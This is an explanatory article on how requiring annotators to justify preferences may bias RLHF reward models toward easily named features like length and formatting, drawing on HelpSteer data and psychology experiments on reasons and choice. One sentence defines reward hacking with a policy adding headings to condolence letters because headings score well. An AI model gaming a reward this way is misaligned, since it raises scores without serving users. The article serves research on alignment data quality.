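# How asking annotators to justify their preferences may bias reward models toward features that are easy to put into words

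## How preference labels, written justifications and reward models fit together

Developers of AI assistants tune their models partly on human judgement. They show a paid annotator two responses to the same prompt and record the annotator's choice, called a preference label. A reward model learns from many thousands of these labels to score any response, and the assistant, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some projects also ask the annotator for a written justification, usually a sentence or two. The worry is that having to write it changes which response the annotator chooses.

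Suppose a user writes that her father has just died and asks how to tell her manager she will be away. One response is four sentences long, kind but not sentimental, and ends with a message she can copy. The other has headings, a checklist and a section on bereavement leave. An annotator slightly prefers the short one, then has to write down why. "Covers leave policy and gives a checklist" takes five seconds to write, and anyone can verify it. "Sounds like someone who has been through this" takes longer to think of and seems like a weak reason once written. The annotator may write it anyway, or she may look again, decide carefully and in good faith that the longer response is more complete, and switch.

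The checklist is a verbalizable feature, a property that an annotator can easily name. The tact of the short reply is a hard-to-name quality, which affects how good the response is but is difficult for people to describe. Verbalizable features can be important. A wrong date, for example, is easy to name and can ruin an answer. Headings are a surface feature, since a writer can add or remove them without changing the substance. Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their extra content is worth, as when annotators regularly pick a 300-word answer over "1989" for the year the Berlin Wall fell. Reward hacking means raising the reward score without improving what the score was meant to measure, as when a policy puts headings on letters of condolence because headings score well.

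### From a choice to a score

The pipeline starts with a prompt and two responses to it. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives the intuition that comparison works because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He adds that the preferred response can be wrong, as long as it is better than the other one.

Interfaces differ in how finely they record the choice. An early one from Anthropic had eight levels of preference and no tie, but its developers still reduced the answer to a binary signal for training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also ruled out ties in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset, because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. They gathered three to five independent labels per pair, averaged the three that agreed best, and left out of training any pair whose average rounded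 to zero. Suppose three annotators all slightly prefer the tactful reply, but one switches sides while looking for something to write. The average now rounds to zero, so the reward model never learns from that pair.

Next comes the reward model. A standard way to fit one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference z between them into a number between 0 and 1. If the tactful reply scores 1.2 and the one with headings scores 0.8, the difference is 0.4. Sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that 60 annotators in 100 would choose the tactful reply. Adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss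 for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose. That loss is 0.51 if she chose the tactful reply and 0.91 if she chose the other, and the larger loss leads to a larger change in the scores.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the idealized assumption behind this step, which is that some fraction of a population would prefer A and each label is a random draw from that population.

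The formula does not include annotators' reasons. A reward model of this kind learns from thousands of pairs of texts, each with a recorded choice, which properties go with being chosen. The feature weight of a property is how much a difference in that property changes the score. If annotators switch to the longer response because they can defend it, the label is the same as if they simply liked long responses, and length gains weight either way.

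In the last step, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm trains the policy to write more responses like the high-scoring ones. Some teams skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Bias in the labels also affects policies trained this way.

All of this assumes that the label records a preference the annotator really had, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question in *Position*. Drawing on decades of behavioural research, they argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. They grant that many comparisons avoid this problem because one response is plainly better. The two replies to the bereaved user are a harder case, because the annotator's preference is slight and she forms it knowing that she will have to give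 a reason. Slight preferences are still worth collecting, because they can capture differences that a rating scale misses. When two responses in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness score, Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Why projects ask for reasons

Preference labels are hard to check because a random choice leaves the same kind of record as a careful one. A written justification gives reviewers something to inspect. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, and human auditors read explanations as one of several quality checks, along with a training phase and attention tests.

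The need to check annotators' work also affects which reasons are acceptable. Under the instructions published in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to HelpSteer2, an annotator's explanation of a choice should be 10–50 words long, contain no vague statements, and avoid first-person phrases such as "I think that". These rules are reasonable for producing usable data, but a reason such as "it felt kinder to me" would break them by being vague and in the first person.

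Researchers also collect justifications to help interpret preferences. NVIDIA's researchers give this as their reason for adding them to HelpSteer2. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI study of prompts on which people's values differ, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn which values lay behind participants' rankings. About a thousand participants ranked responses and rated criteria for what a good response should do or avoid, and they could also write criteria themselves. Before using the criteria, the researchers had language models remove items such as "I like this" and items too subjective to apply. This filtering is sensible, but it probably excludes hard-to-name qualities more often than easily named ones.

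A scalar reward model outputs a number, whereas a generative reward model writes a critique of two responses and then gives a verdict. Generative reward models are a kind of model judge, a language model that compares or scores responses. Early results from training them on human justifications, an obvious source of data, were discouraging. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write the annotators' justifications and then the verdict, and it picked the better response 88.1% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models. A version trained on the verdict alone reached 90.0%, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model built from the same base model reached 91.5%.

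More recent work supervises the explanation directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a judge choosing between only two verdicts can reach the right one with a bad critique, and that training on verdicts alone will reinforce that critique. Their system learns from 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons with human critiques to list the points that a sound critique of a given pair should cover. It then writes such lists for 48,000 comparisons that have only a label. The resulting judges beat the comparison methods on seven benchmarks. Criteria learned from one-fifth of the data thus guide training on the rest.

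*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related gain in the policy trained with the judge. A judge whose training also rewarded consistent reasons produced a better policy than one trained on verdicts alone, with a 7% advantage in creative writing. The paper attributes that advantage to things like required elements and strict word limits, which are easy to put into words, unlike many of the qualities that matter in creative writing. The result is good evidence that reasons help a judge enforce stated constraints, but little evidence that they help it assess style.

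A justification can affect a reward model in two ways. Having to write it may change the annotator's choice, which the model then learns from as an ordinary label, or its text may be used as training data. Some developers combine the two on purpose. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a method, for simulated agents rather than chat assistants, that builds safety justifications into the preference label itself. With chat data, the first effect is more troublesome because the finished label doesn't show whether the choice was changed.

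### Before the choice, with it, or after it

Whether a justification can change a label depends first on when the annotator has to give it.

An annotator who must write down each response's strengths and weaknesses before choosing has those reasons in mind when she decides. Psychologists call this reason analysis, and it has the most potential to affect her choice, in either direction. Milder forms are common. In both HelpSteer projects, annotators rated each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before ranking the pair. These ratings are reasons given as scores instead of words, and under the HelpSteer3 guidelines the ranking should be consistent with the helpfulness score.

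Many projects ask for the choice and the justification in the same task. The HelpSteer3 guidelines list the ranking before the explanation, but unless the software locks the choice, an annotator who struggles to explain it can go back and pick the response that is easier to explain.

A justification written after a choice is final cannot alter that choice, but it could influence later ones. In CoVal, participants ranked four responses to a prompt before they saw any criteria for it. But each participant worked through up to 20 prompts, so from the second prompt on they knew that criteria would follow and had already seen a list of examples. Asking for justifications later and less often weakens this influence. Community Alignment collected explanations turn by turn, while PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations with 1,500 people, generally left open-ended feedback until the conversation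 was over. In an August 2025 account of its work on public input, OpenAI describes participants who ranked four responses, explained their choices, and then scored and wrote rubrics in the same sitting.

These descriptions of procedure show only where asking for justifications could have an effect. HelpSteer2 asked annotators to justify every choice, so its labels cannot show what the same annotators would have chosen if they had not been asked.

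### Human comparisons in 2026

The question matters partly because developers still use human comparisons, though these now tend to influence models indirectly. Lambert writes that nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance of human and AI feedback behind the latest models. In his lecture slides, he calls the picture mixed because academic studies find that synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data, while frontier laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive moat.

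NVIDIA's open models are one current example. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), developers trained a large model as a judge on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data and public votes from the Arena website, where users compare chatbots. The judge then supplied the reward for RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar recipe. Its judge reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before scoring them, an order that leaves the most room for reasons to shape the verdict. The developers also adjust the reward for length and add a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality, which suggests that they do not trust the raw score on length. HelpSteer3 required annotators to justify every choice, so any effect of that requirement on their choices is already in the data used to train both judges.

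People and models also share the labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of annotating pairs against a trusted set of human labels. Language models under human guidance agreed with that set more often than models or people alone, and unaided people fell behind particularly on objective tasks, where a model with tools can check facts. NVIDIA's researchers defend the cost of human comparisons with the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can easily verify. Human comparisons are thus most difficult to replace for the qualities that are hardest to put into words, and a bias toward easily described features would do the most damage there.

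Written rubrics, lists of criteria against which a model judges a response, are the other main source of reward. *Rubricon* (2026) used automatically generated rubrics to train a model on health questions. At every checkpoint, this model outscored one trained on rubrics from a rival method, on a test that graded answers against rubrics written by experts. Both the reward and the test used written criteria, so a quality that no criterion named could not affect either score.

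Rubrics are often still checked against human choices. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a rubric writer trained on HelpSteer2 pairs and rewarded only when its rubric leads the judge to score the preferred response above the other. The system in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), built for models that handle images as well as text, refines or discards any rubric that fails to recover the original preference label. These checks keep rubrics consistent with what people chose, so if having to justify their choices biased them, the checks also favor rubrics that reproduce the bias.

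Written criteria can reward longer answers even when no annotator prefers them. CoVal's full rubrics average 15.4 items per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues note that a full score on one rubric, about universal basic income, would require an overly long answer, although each item was a reasonable request from somebody. Their shorter version, which keeps at most four items per prompt, matched the crowd's ranking of new responses about as well. It scored 0.76 and the full version 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

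There are three views of how requiring a justification affects the preference label. It may distort the choice by moving annotators toward features that are easy to put into words, and the reward model then learns this shift as if it reflected what they actually prefer. It may improve the choice, because annotators who have to explain themselves read more closely and catch errors they would miss in a quick judgment. Or it may matter little, because the known biases toward length and style come mainly from annotators' own habits and from other parts of the pipeline.

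## The view that justifying shifts choices toward what is easy to put into words

The main support for this view comes from psychology experiments in which people gave reasons for liking jams, posters and college courses. The evidence is indirect because none of the experiments involved annotators or AI responses. But unlike HelpSteer2, the experiments included comparison groups that gave no reasons.

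### Plausible reasons and real causes

People readily explain why they like a friend or took a job when asked. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually give these explanations without having observed the cause. They report what would plausibly lead somebody to like that friend or take that job. The report is accurate when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible, but tends to be wrong otherwise.

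One of their examples is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it within 45 seconds of the hint. Fewer than a third ever mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier also used a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he knew did not help anyone. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint said that the decoy had helped and the swinging cord had not.

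Nisbett had found something similar with insomniacs. He and Michael Storms gave them placebo pills and told one group that the pills would cause alertness and a racing heart. This group reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, presumably because they blamed the pill, rather than their worries, for their restlessness. Another group, told that the pills would relax them, took 42% longer. When the experimenters asked why their sleep had changed, people mentioned an exam that had gone well or trouble with a girlfriend. Almost all insisted they had forgotten about the pill after taking it.

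Psychologists still dispute how often people misidentify the reasons for their own judgments. Even on Nisbett and Wilson's account, an annotator who rejects a response because it has the wrong date will probably give that reason correctly. Her reasons for finding a response tactless are harder to identify, because she may not notice which words gave her that impression.

A mistaken reason does not harm an ordinary reward model, though. If the annotator picks the tactful reply to the bereaved user and says she chose it for its "clear structure", the label is still correct. Searching for reasons damages the label only if it changes her choice.

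### How a reason can change a preference

Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, went on to study that second step. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) explains it with the example of someone who looks at a Monet and likes it. When she tries to explain why, the thoughts that come to mind most easily are that some of the colors are not very pleasing and that a haystack is a dull subject. These thoughts imply that she likes the painting less than she first did, and she adopts that attitude. Later, when she is no longer thinking about reasons, her usual way of looking at paintings returns and she likes it again.

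They describe the change as one of weights. People who judge without explaining themselves still weigh many attributes, often sensibly, without knowing how they do it. Looking for reasons gives more weight to attributes that sound like reasons and less to the others. Some invented numbers show how this could change a label. Say the short reply to the bereaved user is 3 points better on tact and the long one is 2 points better on completeness. If the annotator weighs both qualities at 0.5, the short reply wins:

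0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

Now she looks for something to write. Completeness is easier to describe, so its weight rises to 0.7 and the weight of tact falls to 0.3:

0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5

She picks the long reply, although her opinion of each reply's tact and completeness has not changed. If the short reply had been 6 points better on tact, it would have won both times. The effect should therefore show up mostly in close comparisons.

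One objection is that people are good at finding reasons for what they already want, and Wilson and colleagues agree that this often happens. They argue that an attitude changes only if the first reasons that come to mind conflict with it. Someone who likes a painting and thinks "nice colors" will go on liking it, even if the colors had nothing to do with her reaction. They also expect little change with something like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and those are probably the real ones. Many comparisons of AI responses are similar. If one response gets the capital of Australia wrong, that error is both the best reason for rejecting it and the easiest to write down.

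### Jams and courses

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) tested whether giving reasons makes preferences worse, judged against expert opinion. In the first study, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who restaged the experiment for a teaching video, report that experts had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, so their quality varied widely. After tasting, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the control group wrote down why they had chosen their college major. Everyone then rated the jams.

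The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, a critical account of this research, reports how closely students' rankings of the jams correlated with those of trained tasters, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.55 for the control group, who only tasted the jams, and 0.11 for students who also gave reasons.

The critics in The MIT Press Reader point out that the ratings closely matched the reasons students had just written. Wilson would expect this, but students might also have wanted to look consistent. That seems less likely if, as Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe the procedure, the experimenter threw the reasons away and the ratings were anonymous. The critics' objection that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, and so were partly describing memories, is harder to answer.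 In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. Five people are too few to settle anything, but an annotator's situation is more like theirs because she has both responses on the screen while she writes.

The second study used a decision with real consequences. Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students information about nine psychology courses and compared their choices with the opinions of students who had already taken the courses. A control group just read the information. A second group wrote down reasons for and against taking each course. A third group rated, as they read, how much each piece of information made them more or less likely to enroll.

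Both kinds of reflection led to choices that agreed less with the earlier students' opinions, though the findings are less clear-cut than the jam result. According to *Thinking Too Much*, AcaWiki's summary of the paper, students who wrote reasons did not differ significantly from the control group in how they rated the courses, but fewer of them registered for the highly rated ones. Rating every attribute had a stronger effect on both ratings and registrations.

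Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each effect. Writing reasons draws people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Rating every attribute makes their judgments more moderate, so the options look more alike. A student who has considered the meeting time, the reading list and the lecturer one by one may end up giving each about equal weight.

The difference matters for annotation because HelpSteer's attribute ratings resemble the third group's task. If the course result carries over, those ratings would weaken preferences more than they would shift them toward long or heavily formatted responses. More pairs would then be near-ties, which HelpSteer2 discarded. The written explanation would be the more likely source of a systematic shift. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions* cites earlier work by Tordesillas and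 Chaiken for the point that careful thought about a choice need not involve reasons. An experiment on annotators would therefore have to separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of spending longer on the pair.

### Is an expert the right judge of jam?

Both studies count a preference as worse when it departs from expert opinion, but a student who prefers a different jam from the one food experts prefer has not made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues raise this objection to their own earlier work, writing that nobody has grounds to criticize people's choices as long as they are happy with them. So in the poster experiment they asked people later whether they were happy with what they chose, instead of comparing their choices with expert opinion.

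The participants were 43 female undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Each looked at five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which had been popular in a pretest. The other three were humorous and much less popular: a cartoon of animals in a hot air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions. The reasons group had half a page per poster to write why they liked or disliked it. The control group answered questions about their major and career plans.

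Much of the design was meant to keep other people's opinions from influencing participants. The experimenter told the reasons group that they would not have to hand in their writing, then threw the sheets away. Participants put their ratings through a slot in a covered box. After the experimenter announced that the study was over and that each of them could take a poster home as a thank-you, she left the room while they chose. The posters were rolled up in bins with only the blank side showing, and the researchers later identified each person's choice by counting the remaining copies.

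In the control group, 20 of 21 people (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) in the reasons group. The groups' earlier ratings differed in the same direction. On a nine-point scale, the balloon cartoon averaged 3.88 in the control group and 6.17 in the reasons group, while the Monet averaged 7.48 and 6.59.

A different experimenter telephoned the participants at the end of the semester, on average 25 days later, and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what price they would sell it for. On a combined standardized score, the control group averaged 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26, a statistically significant difference. Before choosing, the reasons group had rated the poster they would take at least as highly as the controls had rated theirs, so they had not started out less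 keen. Their ratings had also varied about as much across the posters as the controls' had, so reflection had not made all the posters seem alike.

The students' written reasons suggest that this happened because it was easier to say something good about a humorous poster, such as one of a cat on a rope, than about a painting of water lilies. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although the control group's ratings show that similar students didn't much care for these posters. For the paintings, the averages were 1.59 and 1.20. The attitude that a coder read from each student's reasons also closely predicted her later ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93.

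People could put some feelings into words, though. About 22% of the reasons were reactions or memories, such as a feeling of calm. Annotators under HelpSteer3's rules for explanations would have fewer ways than the Virginia students had to justify liking something for how it feels.

The experiment is small: eight people who gave reasons took a humorous poster, compared with one in the other group. The claim that the old attitude returned is also an inference, because nobody measured the participants' attitudes before they gave reasons. The least satisfied people were those who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster, as the theory predicts, but the researchers could reach only six of them by telephone. Confidence in the result also depends on later work on replications and on who is susceptible. The experiment's strength is that pressure from an audience cannot easily explain the result,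 because nobody was going to read the reasons and nobody saw the choice.

It also answers the objection about taste. A user reading a condolence message does not have to explain why she finds it kind, so she is like the control group, or like the students three weeks later with their posters on the wall. If having to give reasons changes what annotators choose, their labels describe a preference that users will not have when they read the responses. This is a problem even if neither preference is better by any outside standard. Asking for reasons may still be worthwhile for a medical question, because a careful annotator can catch a dangerous mistake that an ordinary user would miss. It is less worthwhile for a condolence message, where the user's own reaction matters most.

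### Preferences that form during the task

Wilson assumes that people have a settled way of judging posters, which giving reasons temporarily disrupts. An annotator comparing two answers to an unfamiliar prompt may have no settled way of judging them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot, and they tried to find out how stable annotators' judgments are.

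In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also looked at 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged that in 25 the annotator had no real preference, and that in 14 the annotator had constructed one from whatever stood out at the time. In one of those 14, the same person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

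Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Random inconsistency would mostly cancel out over many annotators, but some of the inconsistency in PluriHarms was systematic. The less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Requiring reasons could create a worse bias because the requirement applies to every annotator. If it pushes all of them slightly toward the longer response, collecting more labels will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

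This is the best evidence so far that actual annotators' judgments are inconsistent enough that a request for reasons could change them, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether it does. They studied ratings of single items, not choices between two responses, and they concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect finished models. Inattention is a simpler explanation for some of the inconsistency, but they reply that the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks.

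If an annotator has no settled preference, the request for reasons helps form one rather than distorting one she already had. The annotator who could see the Kanye answer as balanced or evasive now has to write one of those words, and the one she thinks of first may decide her vote. This weakens Wilson's idea that the original attitude will come back. The outcome for the reward model is much the same, because the label still depends partly on a writing task that users never do.

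### Four ways the requirement could act on an annotator

"Having to justify a choice" covers several different pressures, and they do not all favor the same responses.

The mechanism Wilson studied is accessibility, meaning what comes to mind in words. It doesn't depend on anyone reading the reasons, since it affected people whose reasons were thrown away. It should favor a response whose merits are easy to name, such as an extra section or a list of steps. It is harder to notice when a response is better because it leaves something out. But accessibility does not always favor the more elaborate response. "Cluttered" comes to mind as easily as "well organized", and people in the poster study also found easy things to say against the paintings.

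A second pressure is defensibility, or what the annotator expects a reviewer to accept. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, propose that people facing a difficult choice look for reasons to resolve the conflict and justify their decision to themselves and others. Simonson (1989) had tested part of this idea with consumer products, using the attraction effect. Suppose shoppers are torn between a durable camera and a light one, and the shop adds a third that is clearly worse than the durable one but not clearly worse than the light one. More shoppers now buy the durable camera, because being clearly better than another option gives them a reason to choose it. According to AcaWiki's *Choice Based on Reasons*, the effect was stronger among people who expected others to evaluate them, and people saw the favored option as easier to justify and less open to criticism.

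This effect requires a third option, which an annotator comparing two responses lacks, though participants in CoVal ranked four. The attraction of a choice that nobody can fault may still carry over to pairs. Picking the response with sources is safe in this sense. So is picking the one that says to see a doctor, because a reviewer is more likely to blame an annotator for approving a confident mistake than for approving excessive caution. However, Shafir and colleagues point out that almost anything can count as a reason, so people can rationalize nearly any decision afterwards. An annotator who prefers the short reply could write "concise and appropriate in tone" and keep her choice. The need to defend her choice will change her label only if she thinks a reviewer is likely to reject that reason. Research on accountability suggests that expecting a reviewer may also make her read more carefully.

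Guidelines can themselves influence choices because they supply vocabulary for justifying them. Wilson and colleagues note that attitudes are more likely to change when a contrary reason is salient, and a list of criteria beside the text box makes some reasons very salient. The direction of the change depends on which criteria are listed. HelpSteer's annotators had to rate verbosity, which gave them a ready-made word for a fault of long answers. Listing completeness instead would have given them a word for a merit of long answers. The effect also depends on how each criterion is defined. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Guidelines that define it as informative would give the second annotator no approved way to say why she prefers the tactful reply.

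Finally, annotators may choose the response that takes less effort to justify. An annotator with many pairs left to label may know that she prefers the tactful reply but choose the other because she can explain it in ten seconds. The jam and poster experiments provide very little evidence about this. Participants had finished writing before they chose, so choosing a humorous poster saved them no work. Effort can affect the label only when the annotator can still change her choice while writing, or when she has learned from earlier pairs which choices are quick to explain. If effort matters, its effects should grow with the required length of the justification and with pay per item, and they should be smaller when annotators can write "no strong reason".

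The table shows how each pressure would probably affect four features that are easy to name. These are inferences from the psychology and from how annotation works, and the experiments above did not test them.

| Pressure | Length | Formatting | Citations | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Favors longer responses, because additions are easier to name than good omissions | Favors visible structure, unless "cluttered" comes to mind first | Favors responses that visibly have them | Either way, depending on whether "balanced" or "evasive" comes to mind |
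| Defensibility | Favors longer responses if reviewers look for omissions | Slightly favors a tidy layout | Strongly favors responses with sources | Favors caution where a confident error would bring blame |
| Guidelines | Favors longer responses if they ask for completeness, shorter ones if they warn against verbosity | Little effect unless they mention structure | Little effect unless they ask for sources | Favors caution or directness, whichever they ask for |
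| Effort | Favors longer responses, because length is visible at a glance | Favors headings and lists for the same reason | Rewards having citations, whether or not they are accurate | Little effect, except where a stock disclaimer is easy to point to |

In a real project, these pressures are most likely to conflict over length. Accessibility, defensibility and effort would mostly push HelpSteer3's annotators toward longer responses, while the verbosity rating gave them a reason to resist. We cannot tell from the psychology which influence was stronger. The pressures do less to favor tact. Guidelines could help by naming it as a criterion, but an annotator would still have to find something in the reply that she could point to as tactful.

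## The view that justifying makes choices more careful

On this view, length bias comes mainly from haste, and asking annotators for reasons is a remedy. An annotator can see which of two responses is longer before reading either, but checking whether the longer one is correct may take several minutes. If the project pays per pair, she may be tempted to choose the longer response without checking. This is often harmless, because longer answers often do contain more. If she has to write something specific about a response, however, she has to read it, and she may then notice problems such as one section repeating another.

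Suppose a user asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. One answer has headings, a dosage table and a confident yes. The other is two sentences long and tells him to ask a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of these drugs. The first answer looks more professional at a glance. An annotator who has to explain why it is better will probably look for a reason in the text, and she may notice that the confident yes is a mistake.

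This argument holds only if haste causes the preference for length and asking for reasons reduces haste or its effects. The evidence below bears mainly on the second condition. Some of it comes from studies that, unlike the jam and poster experiments, used paid annotators, but those annotators judged web pages, not AI responses.

### An experiment with search results

For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search query. In one version of the task, workers gave only a judgment, and in another they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. For each version, the researchers collected five judgments on each of 700 pages and compared them with reference judgments from TREC, a long-running program for evaluating search engines.

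| Measure | Judgment only | Judgment and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Accuracy here is how often workers matched the reference on whether a page was relevant at all. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The researchers calculated these figures without using the excerpts, so the improvement came from asking workers to provide them.

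Their explanation is that finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much work as answering honestly, so a worker gains little by cheating. Workers may also have expected somebody to check their work.

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) analyzed the same data further in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* to check whether the excerpt version had simply attracted more experienced workers. In the part of the data they still had, accuracy rose from 63% to 78.5% among workers who had completed at least 20 tasks and from 61.5% to 74.7% among the rest, so experience does not explain the gain.

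The times are harder to interpret. Experienced workers took only two seconds longer per page when they had to find and copy a passage, so they can hardly have spent much more time reading. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that experienced workers look for supporting text anyway and that the excerpt only makes this step visible. If so, it is unclear why the workers' accuracy rose by 15 points.

The requirement may have changed who did the work. Workers chose their own tasks, and both versions paid five cents. People who wanted to click through quickly may have avoided the excerpt version or given up on it, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The labels are better either way, but the explanation matters for the haste argument, because a requirement that drives away careless workers may do little for an annotator who is already careful. In an earlier study by Zaidan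 and colleagues, with one of the researchers and two students as annotators, marking supporting passages doubled the time the work took.

Annotators of AI responses also usually write justifications in their own words, and the results for justifications of this kind are weaker. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labeling study by Chang and colleagues (2017) in which asking for written justifications did not by itself raise accuracy. In a language task that Drapeau and colleagues (2016) designed, workers justified their answers, saw an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their minds. This generally helped, but spending the same money on more labels helped more.

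The difference between copying and writing may explain part of this. Copying a relevant excerpt is evidence that the worker at least looked at the page. But an annotator can write "more detailed and better organized" about almost any longer response without reading the two responses. Annotators can also now have a language model justify a random choice in seconds, which weakens the assumption that faking a reason takes as much work as finding a real one. To counter haste, justifications probably need to cite something specific, such as the sentence that decided the choice. HelpSteer3's rule against vague statements partly addresses this.

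### What reviewers can do with the reasons

In a third version of the task, McDonnell and colleagues passed one worker's judgment and excerpt to a second worker, who could confirm or change the judgment. Of every 100 first judgments about whether a page was relevant, 22 were wrong. The second workers corrected 18 of those 22 and introduced no new errors.

The excerpts helped them distinguish slips from disagreements about what the searcher needed, which they could not have done from the labels alone. For a query about adopting a dog, one worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" but then copied a passage offering rescue dogs to new homes, so the reviewer concluded that the worker had clicked the wrong option. Another worker marked a different rescue site "definitely relevant". The reviewer lowered this to "probably relevant" because the site was Australian and the searcher seemed to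 be American.

Reviewers of AI comparisons can benefit in the same way. Suppose two annotators disagree about the replies to the bereaved user. One writes "gives her a message she can send" and the other writes "leaves out bereavement leave". Both have evidently read the replies and care about different things, so the project might keep both labels or clarify its guidelines. If one had written "fixes the coding error", which has nothing to do with these replies, a reviewer would have good reason to check the rest of that annotator's work.

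Comparing justifications automatically is less dependable. In the 2016 experiment, discarding judgments whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts raised the accuracy of the combined judgments from 92% to 96%. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) scaled the design up to about 25,000 judgments, and the same kind of filter lowered accuracy.

Justifications can provide these benefits whether or not writing them improves anyone's judgment, so researchers could still collect them while worrying that writing them distorts annotators' choices.

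### Having to answer to somebody

Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation that one will have to justify one's views to others. Much of the research supports the view that it makes people more careful. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) summarizes earlier experiments in which people who expected to explain themselves remembered more of the evidence in a legal case and gave less weight to whatever they had read first. They also predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately. The haste argument depends on annotators resisting first impressions, since length is among the first things they see.

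But the effect depends on the circumstances. Tetlock told the journalist Beck (2017) that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good." In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed when it helps. It is more likely to help when, among other conditions, people don't know their audience's views, the audience is interested in how they decide rather than what they decide, and they learn of the accountability before forming an opinion. Ordinary annotation work does not consistently meet these conditions.

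Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on capital punishment, affirmative action, a nuclear freeze and university tuition. Some expected to defend their views to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose politics they did not know. Others answered anonymously. People who knew the listener's politics tended to move their stated views toward that person's, while people who did not know were more likely to think through possible objections in advance.

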